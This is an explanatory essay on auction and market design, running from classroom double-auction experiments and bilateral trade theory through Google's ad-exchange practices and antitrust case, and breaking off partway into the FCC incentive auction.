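The Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin, who published the first experiments of this kind in 1948, thought they often would not. His students walked around the room and bargained in pairs until they made a deal or time ran out, and he wrote the price of each deal on the blackboard. In 46 such markets, the number of trades exceeded the competitive number 42 times, as in the example with four trades, and never fell below it. Prices varied widely, and the students realised only a fraction of the possible gains, according to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Average prices were also consistently lower than the theory predicted. *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited* (Berczi, 1979)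 reports that Chamberlin found this surprising and could not explain it. He suspected that economists, who know the competitive price themselves, had unconsciously assumed that buyers and sellers know it too.

In Chamberlin's experiment, each student dealt with one other person at a time and had a single chance to trade. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) changed both features. Students called out their bids and asks to the whole room. They also traded for several periods of five to ten minutes and could trade again with the same card in each one. Smith could not see how traders would find the competitive price without learning from experience.

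His first test had 11 buyers, with values from $0.75 to $3.25, and 11 sellers with the same range of costs. The competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00.

| Period | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00, as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |

Smith did not calculate efficiency, but it can be calculated from his records for some periods. The most the group could gain was $7.50. In the fifth period only the six buyers with the highest values and the six sellers with the lowest costs traded, so the group gained the full amount. In the fourth period a buyer and a seller who should have stayed out also traded, and efficiency was at most 93 per cent.

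Prices approached the competitive level in eight of the ten tests, with groups far smaller than economists had thought necessary. One exception was a test in which every seller had the same cost, $3.10, which was also the competitive price. No seller could make a profit at that price, and trades settled about 20 cents above it. Smith's students had been trading for imaginary profits. When he repeated the test with real money and paid an extra 5 cents for each trade, every trade in the third period was at exactly $3.10.

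The other exception came when Smith let only the sellers make offers, as in a shop. He expected high prices, and early on five buyers did pay between $2.69 and $2.80, when the competitive price was $2.25. They then watched later buyers pay as little as $2.00. In the following periods they refused high offers, and prices stayed mostly below the competitive level until Smith allowed buyers to bid again. This was only one class, but it suggests that prices depend on who may make offers, and that making an offer can reveal how keen a trader is.

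Smith concluded that even small groups tend towards the competitive price, provided they do not collude and can see all the bids, asks and trades.

### Two thousand classroom markets

Economics teachers have repeated the experiment ever since. Many use MobLab, an online platform that runs it the same way each time. Colin Camerer of Caltech and his colleagues pooled MobLab's records. Caltech's *Famous Economics Experiment Reproduced Thousands of Times* reports 2,000 experiments that always gave the same results.

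That holds better for prices than for gains from trade. In the most common design, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units, and theory predicted 13 trades at a price of 110 to 114. Across all the designs, prices started on average about 15 per cent above the competitive level and ended less than 2 per cent above it. The students made about 10 per cent fewer trades than predicted. Average efficiency was 81.5 per cent, ranging from 72.7 per cent in England to 86.0 per cent in Spain. A minority of chaotic markets pulled these averages down.

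Most classes played only one or two periods, and few students earned money. Camerer's team estimated that efficiency would rise to about 92 per cent with practice. An earlier laboratory study with a similar design reached about 96 per cent. Just under half of the lost gains came from traders who should have stayed out, and the rest came from profitable trades that nobody made.

### Programs that bid at random

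In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of this performance depends on the traders. Gary Becker had already shown that some market regularities appear even if individuals do not act rationally, but Ladley explains in a 2012 review that such models were hard to analyse before computer simulation. Gode and Sunder ran double auctions with 12 traders, using graduate business students in some and simple programs they called "zero-intelligence" traders in others.

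These programs had no memory, did not learn and did not try to make a profit. One version made random offers without limits and often traded at a loss. In the other, each buyer picked a random bid between zero and its value, and each seller picked a random ask between its cost and some upper limit. The restricted programs realised close to 100 per cent of the possible gains, about as much as the students, while the unrestricted ones realised much less.

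The example with four buyers and four sellers shows why random offers can work so well. Suppose asks cannot exceed $10. The chance that one random bid from a buyer with value v crosses one random ask from a seller with a lower cost c is

(v − c)² ÷ (2v × (10 − c)).

| | $1 seller | $3 seller | $5 seller | $7 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 buyer | 45% | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| $8 buyer | 34% | 22% | 11% | 2% |
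| $6 buyer | 23% | 11% | 2% | 0 |
| $4 buyer | 13% | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The traders with the most to gain are the most likely to trade, so they tend to trade early. The rules of the double auction strengthen this tendency, because a new bid must beat the best bid so far and the $4 buyer cannot bid more than $4.

Mistakes also reduce total gains only slightly. If nobody trades at a loss and the traders continue until no profitable pair is left, their total gains must be $12, $13 or $15, whatever order they trade in, so efficiency in this market cannot fall below 80 per cent. A high efficiency figure is therefore less impressive than it seems, and the fair comparison is with the worst that careless traders could do.

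The lowest possible score depends on the values and costs of the people who should stay out of the market. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, say this influence on efficiency has been neglected. If the $4 buyer valued the good at only $2, displacing the $6 buyer would waste $4 instead of $2. But a random bid from that buyer would cross a random ask from the $1 seller less than 3 per cent of the time, instead of 13 per cent.

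### How much credit the rules deserve

Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency of double auctions comes largely from their structure and not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. Gjerstad and Shachat disagree because the good results depended on the ban on losses, which they do not consider a market rule. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because it does not know that value. The ban therefore describes sensible behaviour by the traders. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly argues that the random programs are more rational than people had believed.

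Gjerstad and Shachat seem right to treat the ban on trading at a loss as part of the traders' behaviour rather than the market's rules. Smith also told his students not to trade at a loss, but he could do so only because he had written their cards. Refusing bad deals takes little intelligence, yet a trader who can do only this will do well in a double auction, which counts in favour of the rules. In a market like Ruth and Ben's, even refusing bad deals is hard, because people do not know which deals are bad.

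*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the 1993 results and traces them to a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. After every trade, Gode and Sunder cancelled all remaining offers and had the programs draw new ones. In many real exchanges old offers stay in place, so a program that has made one poor offer may be stuck with it.

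The claim that prices also converge to the competitive level is weaker. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that average prices among random traders can be far from that level when supply and demand have different shapes, and that the size of the gap can be predicted with simple probability. Suppose that all four sellers have a cost of $5 and the buyers' cards are unchanged. Only three buyers will pay more than $5, so one seller is left over and the competitive price is $5. Random asks lie between $5 and $10, so no trade can happen below $5 and nearly all happen above it. If one random bid and one random ask cross, and the price is on average halfway between them, the $10 buyer pays an average of $7.50, the $8 buyer $6.50 and the $6 buyer $5.50. The average of these three prices is $6.50, which is 30 per cent above the competitive price. In the original example the cards are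 nearly symmetrical, so errors above and below the competitive price roughly cancel.

Even where the average price is right, individual prices vary a lot when programs bid at random. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the standard deviation of prices within a typical trading period was 8.53 for random programs and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for a simple learning program, which used past offers to estimate its chance of a deal and chose the offer with the best expected profit.

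The MobLab records show the same division. If successive prices are independent random draws, a rise is usually followed by a fall, and the correlation between one price change and the next is −0.5. Among the students it was −0.46, so within a period their prices moved much like those of random programs. But the spread narrowed from one period to the next, which cannot happen with programs that have no memory. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, also separates market outcomes that occur even with simple-minded traders from those that depend on intelligence. Efficiency is fairly robust to simple-minded traders, but stable prices need traders who learn.

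### Two traders

Programs that bid at random have one advantage over people because they never hold out for a better deal. Given enough time, one such buyer and one such seller will trade whenever the buyer's value is above the seller's cost, while two shrewd people may hold out and fail to trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one buyer and a seller with a single object, each of whom knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps the other's. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules can achieve full efficiency with voluntary participation and no outside subsidy while also making it best for each trader to report their true value when the other does too.

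The honesty condition is weaker than strategy-proofness, which requires honesty to be best whatever the other person does. The economist William Vickrey had already shown that no strategy-proof rule can be fully efficient without a subsidy. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet then found rules that achieved both under the weaker condition, but some traders could expect to lose by taking part.

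The theorem covers every way of bargaining, including haggling, even though hagglers do not report their values to anyone. A go-between could ask each person privately for their value and then bargain for them exactly as they would have done. Lying to the go-between would be like following the wrong strategy in the original bargaining, so nobody would gain by it. Any result that people can reach by bargaining can therefore also be reached by honest reports.

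The proof is short if both values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. If the object always goes to the person who values it more, a buyer with value v gets it with probability v, the chance that the seller's value is lower.

1. A buyer whose value is slightly higher, by a small amount e, could act as if it were not. She would trade just as often and gain e more each time, or v × e on average. Her expected gain must therefore rise with v at a rate of at least v, because otherwise she would rather understate her value.
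2. Starting from zero at the lowest value, her expected gain is at least v²/2. Averaged over all possible values, that is 1/6 of a dollar.
3. By the same argument the seller needs an average of 1/6 as well.
4. The object is worth, on average, only 1/6 of a dollar more to a buyer who gets it than to the seller, once the occasions with no trade count as zero. The traders need 1/3 between them, so an outsider would have to pay in the other 1/6.

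Without that subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that under the best possible rules, the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A simple way to achieve this is for both to name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for (2/3)c + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids (2/3)v + 1/12.

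Suppose the buyer's value is 60 cents and the seller's cost is 40. The buyer bids about 48 cents and the seller asks for about 52, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of 20 cents. The buyer's low bid is still sensible, because she does not know the seller's cost. If she bid 60 cents, she would trade 52.5 per cent of the time at an average price of 51 cents and expect to gain 4.6 cents. With a bid of 48 cents, she trades 35 per cent of the time at an average price of 42.5 cents and expects to gain 6.1 cents.

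To find the average gain under this procedure, let d be the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. For positive d, the probability density is 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64.

| Rules | Chance of a trade | Average gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trade when the buyer values the object more (impossible without subsidy) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
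| Both name a price and split the difference | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Trade at 50 cents if both agree | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |

Splitting the difference loses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 per cent of the gains, because the trades that fail are the ones worth least. The fixed price is strategy-proof, because neither trader can influence it, but it rules out a trade between a buyer who values the good at 90 cents and a seller who values it at 55.

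Myerson and Satterthwaite's result depends on its assumptions. Suppose the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, each equally likely. A fixed price of $2 then produces every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that this stops working if there is even a small chance of values in between. They also assumed that a person's wealth does not affect how much they would pay for the object. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead supposed that people would pay more for the object if they were richer. Two traders can then sometimes trade efficiently, for example if their private information does not affect their preferences too strongly.

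### Why the loss shrinks as traders join

When there is only one buyer and one seller, the buyer can bid low because the seller has no one else to sell to. With many traders, a low bid mostly lets another buyer make the trade instead.

Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, studied a market with m buyers and m sellers, each trading one unit. Everyone submits offers at once rather than trading continuously, and the operator sets a single price that equates supply and demand in those offers. In any equilibrium, the amount by which traders misstate their values shrinks at least in proportion to 1/m, and the share of the gains from trade that is lost shrinks in proportion to 1/m². Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, had earlier studied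 how quickly competition limits misstatement under a related pricing rule.

The square comes from two effects. With m traders on each side, neighbouring offers are roughly 1/m apart. A buyer who shades her bid by much more than that is likely to fall behind someone else and miss a good trade, so she shades by about 1/m. Shading then prevents trades only between people whose values are within about 1/m of each other. Those people make up about 1/m of the market, and each lost trade was worth only about 1/m. Multiplying the two gives 1/m².

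The theorem gives only the rate at which the loss shrinks. If the loss started at 16 per cent for one pair and fell exactly with the square of the number of pairs, ten pairs would lose about 0.16 per cent.

The working-paper version compares the double auction with two rules whose losses fall more slowly as m grows. With a fixed price, the loss falls only in proportion to 1/√m, because the numbers of willing buyers and sellers differ by chance and some traders on the larger side cannot trade. With a dual price, where buyers pay more than sellers receive, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m.

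Under one dual-price rule, applied to the cards from the start of this section, the operator cancels the least valuable trade, between the $6 buyer and the $5 seller, and uses their offers as prices. The $10 and $8 buyers pay $6 each, and the $1 and $3 sellers receive $5 each. Nobody who trades can change their own price, so honesty is the best strategy. The cancelled trade would have provided $1 of the $15 in possible gains, and the operator keeps another $2. A market with a hundred traders on each side would still lose only one trade. In a large double auction, traders gain so little from dishonest offers that these safeguards help very little.

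### The same rules with a share that pays everyone the same

In all these experiments each trader had a private value, and nobody could resell. Smith mentioned in his 1962 article that other experimenters could allow resale to study speculation. He did so himself in 1988, with Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams.

They kept the double auction but replaced the cards with shares that paid a dividend after each of 15 periods. In one version the dividend was 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, or 24 cents on average. A share was therefore worth $3.60 at the start (15 × $0.24), and its value fell by 24 cents after each period until it reached zero. All the traders knew this, and they all received the same dividend per share. The traders had little to gain from trading except by shifting risk, and under the conditions of the no-trade theorem they would not have traded at all.

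They traded heavily. In 14 of 22 experiments the price rose well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed.

The double auction worked in 1962 partly because each trader's card set a price limit that did not depend on anyone else. A buyer with a $6 card loses money by paying $7, however keen other people are. But a trader who pays $5 for a share worth $3 can still make a profit if someone else then pays $6, so the highest sensible bid depends on what others will do. Traders cannot be sure of that from public prices, and a run of rising prices can make buying look better.

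A bubble would not show up in efficiency figures, because the shares pay the same total dividends whoever owns them. It moves money from those who buy late to those who sell in time, but does not reduce the gains from trade in the way that Chamberlin's extra trades did. Groups that had already traded in such a market produced fewer bubbles, but some still produced them.

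## Google's advertising auctions and trust in the auctioneer

Smith's students could hear every bid and ask, so they did not have to trust the person running the market. Web advertisers send their bids privately to an exchange, which tells each of them whether it won and what it owes. If the exchange cheats, a bidder may have no way of noticing. Google's case is unusually well documented because a US antitrust trial made many of its internal documents public.

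### How a page sells its advertising space

Advertising space on a web page often sells while the page is still loading. Mansour, Muthukrishnan and Nisan (2012), in *Doubleclick Ad Exchange Auction*, set out the steps for Google's exchange, whose rules they helped to design:

1. Someone opens a page that has an empty slot.
2. The publisher, meaning the owner of the site, sends the exchange the page's details, some information about the reader and the lowest price it will accept.
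3. The exchange passes information about the page and the reader to ad networks, which represent advertisers.
4. Each network sends back an advertisement and a bid.
5. The exchange picks a winner and a price.
6. The page appears with the winning advertisement in the slot.

All of this takes a few hundred milliseconds, and it can happen tens of billions of times a day.

Google owns tools at every stage. Small advertisers use Google Ads, formerly called AdWords, and big ones use DV360. Both tools bid on Google's exchange, AdX. Publishers use an ad server, the program that decides which advertisement fills each slot. According to *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (Castel, 2025), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, Google's ad server, DFP, had at least 91 per cent of the world market from 2018 to 2022. In a 2016 email included in the Department of Justice's trial slides,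 a Google employee compared the arrangement to Goldman or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

Google also earned a share of each sale. *Bidding Strategies & Auction Mechanisms* (2014), a set of internal Google slides, lists AdX's usual fee as 20 per cent and Google's total cut of advertising bought through AdWords as 32 per cent.

### Why honest bids are best under the second-price rule

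AdX originally used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey analysed this rule in 1961. Suppose a shoe shop values a thousand views in an ad slot at $10, a hotel chain at $6 and a bank at $3, and the publisher's minimum price for them is $2. If all three bid their values, the shop wins, pays $6 and gains $4.

To see why no advertiser can do better by lying, take one who values the slot at v. Let B be the highest of the other bids, or the publisher's minimum if that is higher. The advertiser can lie by bidding either more or less than v.

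- Bidding above v changes the result only if B lies between v and the bid. The advertiser then wins a slot worth v and pays B, which is more. If the hotel chain bids $12, it pays $10 for a slot worth $6 to it and loses $4.
- Bidding below v changes the result only if B lies between the bid and v. The advertiser then loses a slot it could have had for less than v. If the shop bids $5, the hotel chain gets the slot and the shop misses its $4 gain.

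In every other case the advertiser wins or loses as it would have with an honest bid, and pays the same price. If the shop bids $7, it still pays $6. The argument holds whatever the others bid, so the rule is strategy-proof, and the slot goes to the advertiser who values it most.

### An operator who invents a bid

The proof assumes that B does not depend on the advertiser's own bid. Suppose the operator reads all the bids and tells the shop that the runner-up bid $9.99. The shop pays $9.99 and gains one cent. It cannot tell from what it sees that the operator lied, because a rival might really have bid that much. The lie raises the price by $3.99, and an exchange that charges 20 per cent keeps about 80 cents of that.

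An operator can do the same with a real bidder's help. In an example from *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (2020), the auctioneer sees the highest bid, asks the runner-up to raise hers to just below it, and shares the extra money with her. A minimum price based on an advertiser's past bids has a similar but slower effect, since an honest bid now raises the price later.

Advertisers who suspect any of this will stop bidding their true values. If the shop expects to pay about what it bids, it should bid less than $10, and it again has to guess what its rivals will do.

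### The trilemma

The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if its operator cannot profit by secretly departing from the announced rules. A departure is secret if each bidder sees only what it could have seen in an honest auction with different rival bids.

Their paper *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020) covers the sale of one item to bidders whose private values are independent draws from the same distribution. It considers only the auctions that earn the seller the most money on average, which sell to the highest bidder above a well-chosen minimum price. Such an auction can be sealed (everyone bids once, in private), strategy-proof or credible, but it cannot be all three. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) summarises the result as three auctions that each lack one property:

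| Auction, with the best minimum price | Sealed | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The reason that no sealed auction can have both of the other properties takes three steps.

1. Hold the rivals' bids fixed, and let t be the lowest bid that would win.
2. In a strategy-proof auction the winner must pay exactly t. If the price varied among winning bids, the bidder would pick the cheapest one instead of its true value. If the price were above t, a bidder whose value lay between the two would deliberately bid low and lose. If it were below t, such a bidder would overbid to win.
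3. The number t depends on the rivals' bids, which the winner cannot see. The operator can therefore claim that t was anything up to the winner's own bid.

A credible sealed auction has to avoid the third step, so its price can depend only on the winner's own bid. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) extends this result to operators who are not maximising revenue, showing that every sealed, credible auction is a pay-as-bid auction. An operator could also post a fixed price and choose at random among the advertisers willing to pay it. Everyone would then have reason to be honest, but the operator would earn less, so the trilemma does not cover this case.

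The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what it should pay, and an operator who gave the slot to a lower bidder would only lose money. But the auction is not strategy-proof, as the food banks found when they chose it. Bids can also become unstable. Overture, an early seller of advertising next to search results, used first-price auctions, and advertisers' bids often climbed gradually and then suddenly dropped. Two advertisers can outbid each other by a cent at a time until one gives up, and the other then has no reason to keep paying so much.

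In an open ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. Bidders do best to stay in until the price reaches their value, just as they do best to bid their value in a second-price auction. The operator could still pretend that a rival was bidding, but it would not know when to stop. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10, and the hotel chain drops out at $6. If the operator stops there, it gets $6. If it fakes a rival up to $7, the shop stays in with a probability of three-quarters, because the operator knows only that the shop's value is above $6. The fake bid would therefore bring in $5.25 on average. In the sealed auction, the operator can see the shop's $10 bid, so it can fake a rival bid without this risk.

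The ascending auction needs many rounds of messages, which is a problem when a page has to load in a fraction of a second. A later section covers a related descending auction that the US government used, where speed mattered less.

Akbarpour and Li assume that the auction's operator wants the highest possible price. An operator with a stake in one of the bidders may have a different goal, and then even a first-price auction is open to abuse. *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* describes an auctioneer who tells the highest bidder what the runner-up bid, so that the highest bidder can lower its bid and split the saving with the auctioneer.

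### What Google did with the bids

Google represented advertisers on AdX, an exchange that it also ran. In the mid-2010s publishers began to use header bidding, which asks several other exchanges for bids and passes the best one to Google as the price to beat. Google's *AdX/AdMob first price bidder*, an internal document about a later change to the auction rules, explains how AdX treated such bids. Suppose an AdWords advertiser bid $4, the next bid on AdX was $1 and the best outside bid was $2. AdX already had the outside bid, so the AdWords advertiser won and paid $2. This was called Last Look, and the document notes that the industry considered it unfair.

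The outside bidders had to commit to a price without seeing anyone else's bid. They could also expect to win mostly when no Google advertiser thought the reader was worth more, a form of adverse selection like the one Ruth and Ben faced.

A programme called Dynamic Revenue Share changed the fee instead. If an advertiser on AdX bid $10 and AdX took 20 per cent, the publisher would get $8 and prefer an outside offer of $8.50. If AdX cut its fee to 10 per cent for that one slot, the publisher would get $9 and AdX would win.

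Project Bernanke, launched in November 2013, changed the bids themselves. In its slides, Google described it as raising the first bid and lowering the second while keeping the same margin. AdX let each network submit its highest bid and an optional second bid that could set the price. In an example from Mansour and colleagues, a network has bids of $10 and $8, and the best outside bid is $5. If the network reports the $8 bid, the publisher gets $8. If it doesn't, the publisher gets $5, and the network can still charge its advertiser $8.

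This hypothetical example shows how a network could use the difference. It ignores fees and assumes that an advertiser whose bid Google raises still pays only its original bid.

| Slot | Bids from Google's advertisers | Best outside bid | Publisher's minimum | Publisher gets, unaltered bids | Publisher gets, altered bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 and $8 | $5 | $2 | $8 | $5 |
| Second | $4 | $6 | $2 | $4 | $6 |
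| Third | $1 | None | $2 | No sale | $2 |
| Total | | | | $12 | $13 |

Google saves $3 on the first slot, then uses $2 of it to top up the bid for the second and $1 to top up the bid for the third. The first publisher loses more than a third of its income, while publishers as a group gain $1. But the second slot now goes to an advertiser who values it at $4 instead of one who values it at $6, so the market loses some of the possible gains from trade.

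Google reported a similar pattern, saying that Bernanke raised total payments to publishers by 8.8 per cent and left the average price unchanged. The *Wall Street Journal* earned 21 per cent more, although its average price fell by 7 per cent. ESPN earned 16 per cent more, while its prices fell by 15 per cent.

Texas and other states gave a different account in their lawsuit. Mi3's *Three ways 17 US states say Google fleeced billions* describes their example, in which Ford wins a slot and pays $18. The exchange sets the price at $9, the third-highest bid, and the *Herald* gets $7.20 after Google's fee. The states alleged that Bernanke cut publishers' revenues by more than 40 per cent, and that Google used the money to win slots its advertisers would otherwise have lost. As the table suggests, both sets of figures could be accurate for different slots. But Google's are totals from its own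 analysis, and the states were arguing a case.

Mansour and colleagues had calculated that publishers would lose little if networks hid their second bids, provided no network was too large. With k networks of equal size, the publisher loses at most 1/k of the price when the winning network hides its second bid. Google's network was far too large for this result to reassure publishers much. By Google's own count, its network won 5.32 billion of the 7.49 billion slots that AdX sold each day. Even after Bernanke, Google's own second bids set the price for 34 per cent of the slots its network won, other networks' bids for 16 per cent, and the publisher's minimum for the rest.

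According to Mansour and colleagues, AdWords had a contractual obligation to run a second-price auction among its advertisers. Publishers knew less, and Google acknowledged in a court filing quoted in ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims* that "the details of Project Bernanke's operations are not disclosed to publishers". Google denied having an unfair advantage and said its data was comparable to what other buying tools had.

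### The move to first prices

Most display advertising exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions in 2018 and 2019, as *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) reports. Header bidding worked badly with second-price auctions, and bidders wanted more transparency. Advertisers had also complained about opaque minimum prices, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023). Google said publicly that its switch would simplify buying for advertisers.

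Google's internal document gives a more specific reason. AdX was under pressure to give up Last Look, and without it AdX would have had to compare the runner-up bid on its own exchange with the outside bid. In the example above, the runner-up's $1 would lose to the outside $2, even though the AdWords advertiser was willing to pay $4. Google's buying side therefore wanted AdX to compare the full bids from its tools directly with outside bids. AdX made this change in September 2019, and Google agreed to stop using outside bids to work out its own.

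Google had considered the change in 2014. It calculated that first prices would raise revenue by 114 per cent if nobody changed their bids. But if Google's network cut its bids to 60 per cent of their former level and other buyers cut theirs to 40 per cent, revenue would fall by 3 per cent. Most of the gain therefore depended on advertisers not lowering their bids.

When the change came, Google wrote a program that predicts the competing bids and lowers each advertiser's bid accordingly, so advertisers don't have to guess. The program learns from the highest competing bid, which AdX now shows every bidder after each auction. Google had expected that, without the program, it would lose 30 per cent of AdWords' revenue on AdX web auctions and 10 per cent of DV360's. After Google introduced it, AdWords' revenue stayed level and DV360's rose 3 per cent.

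Advertisers who use Google's tools can therefore keep bidding their true values. They now have to trust a Google program to lower their bids in their interest, instead of trusting the exchange's report of the second bid. Google also required that program to preserve a 15 per cent margin for AdWords.

### What the court found and what it ordered

The US government and several states sued Google in 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges. Castel lists five practices that she found anticompetitive:

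- Tying: Google made publishers use DFP if they wanted real-time bids from AdWords advertisers through AdX.
- First Look: AdX could win a slot by beating the publisher's minimum price before other exchanges had a chance to bid.
- Last Look: AdX could see the other exchanges' bids.
- Dynamic Revenue Share: AdX lowered its fee on slots that had drawn high outside offers.
- Unified Pricing Rules: from about 2019, publishers could not set a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

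Brinkema rejected Google's arguments that the law let it choose whom to deal with and that its practices benefited competition. But she also found that Google's purchases of DoubleClick and another company were not anticompetitive, and that the government had not shown that ad networks for advertisers were a separate market.

Bernanke is not on the list. In 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that the states had plausibly alleged that Bernanke was anticompetitive, so the claim could go ahead, but the court did not decide whether it was true. The advertising company PubMatic was still making the accusation in March 2026, in its *Amended Complaint* (2026). The court record therefore establishes that Google favoured its own exchange, but not that it cheated anyone through Bernanke. The documents described here also don't show Google inventing a second bid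 to overcharge an advertiser, as in the shoe shop example. Most of the complaints concern publishers and rival exchanges.

The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and publish the code that DFP uses to choose the final winner. It argued that only such changes would convince the market that competition was fair. In September 2026 she refused both requests (PPC Land, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, 2026). She instead ordered Google to connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source bidding system, to share data and to stop favouring itself in bidding. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work.

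Google had offered many of these changes itself. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, calls them a good first step but objects that they last six years instead of the fifteen the government wanted, and that the data-sharing rules leave out DV360. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance. Google has sought to appeal the 2025 ruling, and the government has left open an appeal of its own.

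Disclosing how an auction works doesn't prove that the operator followed the rules in any particular sale. The monitor may be able to check that, but advertisers and publishers will have to rely on the monitor.

### Auctions that bidders can check

A bidder in a first-price auction can check its price itself, because the price should equal its bid, but in a second-price auction it needs evidence about other people's bids. The operator could publish every bid, but this would show each advertiser's rivals what it pays for every kind of reader, and the operator could still publish an invented bid.

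Cryptography offers a partial solution. In an auction proposed by the computer scientists Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg, each bidder first pays a deposit and sends a commitment, a scrambled version of its bid that nobody else can read and that the bidder cannot later change. After all the commitments arrive, the bidders reveal their bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest revealed bid or the minimum price, whichever is higher. Anyone who does not reveal a bid loses the deposit.

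The deposits matter because the operator can also commit to fake bids. Suppose it submits fake bids of $7, $8, $9, $11 and $12 and waits until the shoe shop has revealed its $10. It would then reveal the fakes up to $9 but not the other two. The shop would pay $9 instead of $6, but the operator would lose two deposits, which can be set high enough to exceed its $3 gain. If the operator commits only to a fake bid of $9, it loses no deposit, but it has in effect set a $9 minimum before knowing the shop's value, and it risks making no sale.

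This auction is strategy-proof, credible and as profitable as possible for the seller, and it needs only two rounds. It avoids the trilemma because it gives bidders evidence that an ordinary sealed auction does not. The guarantee holds only if the operator cannot break the code and very high values are rare enough. The original version used a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls, so that the operator could not block bids or show different bidders different commitments. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later versions. Chitra and colleagues showed that any public broadcast channel could replace the blockchain. Another version covers some auctions with several winners, but the guarantee fails once the rules about who can win together become too complicated.

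An extra round of messages would also be hard to fit into auctions that take a few hundred milliseconds and run billions of times a day. A commitment protects a bid only from the moment the bidder makes it. If AdWords changed an advertiser's bid and then committed to the altered one, every check would still pass. To prevent this, the advertiser would have to commit to the bid directly, not through Google's tool.

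## The US auction that bought back television frequencies

In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, ran a year-long auction to buy frequencies from television stations and sell them to mobile phone companies. The buying half was a descending clock auction, in which the buyer starts with high offers and lowers them until only as many sellers remain as it needs.

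Epstein (2017), who headed the FCC's task force, gave the main results in *Remarks of Gary M Epstein*. The auction moved 84 megahertz of spectrum, the width of 14 television channels, to wireless use. Of the 175 stations that sold, 145 gave up their frequencies and 30 took a smaller payment to move to a lower band. Most of the 145 planned to keep broadcasting by sharing another station's channel. The FCC also assigned new channels to 957 stations that had not sold. According to Benton's *The Incentive Auction "By the Numbers"* (2017), the stations received $10.05 billion, the phone companies bid $19.8 billion, and $7.3 billion went towards reducing the federal deficit.

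### Why phone companies would pay more

A station's licence lets it broadcast from one place on one channel. By early 2017 only 13 per cent of American households with television relied on an aerial (Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, 2017, *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*). Most of the rest used cable or satellite. Meanwhile, smartphones had driven rapid growth in mobile data for a decade. The FCC's chairman told Fortune (2017) that low frequencies are especially good for rural coverage.

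A licence could still be worth a lot to a broadcaster. Cable companies have to carry full-power local stations, so these stations reach homes that never use an aerial. Some owners had little interest in selling, and the E. W. Scripps group stayed out of the auction because it thought prices were too low.

Stations and phone companies could not easily make private deals. A television licence did not permit mobile service, and phone companies needed a continuous block of frequencies free of television. If a city had stations on eight of the channels the FCC wanted to clear, and all eight had to agree, each could demand most of the gain for itself. Economists call this the holdout problem.

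The FCC economist Evan Kwerel proposed a way to remove the eight owners' vetoes. If the city has four more stations on lower channels, the FCC can buy out any eight of the twelve and move the remaining four to the lower channels. All twelve owners then compete to sell. Stations could refuse to sell, but the FCC could make them change channels. It paid their moving costs, and a move could reduce the population a station reached by at most 0.5 per cent.

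### How the auction worked

Congress authorised the auction in 2012, and bidding began in March 2016. Each stage had the same steps:

1. The FCC set a target for the amount of spectrum to clear, which fixed the number of channels left for television.
2. It offered each participating station a price for its licence and lowered the offers round by round.
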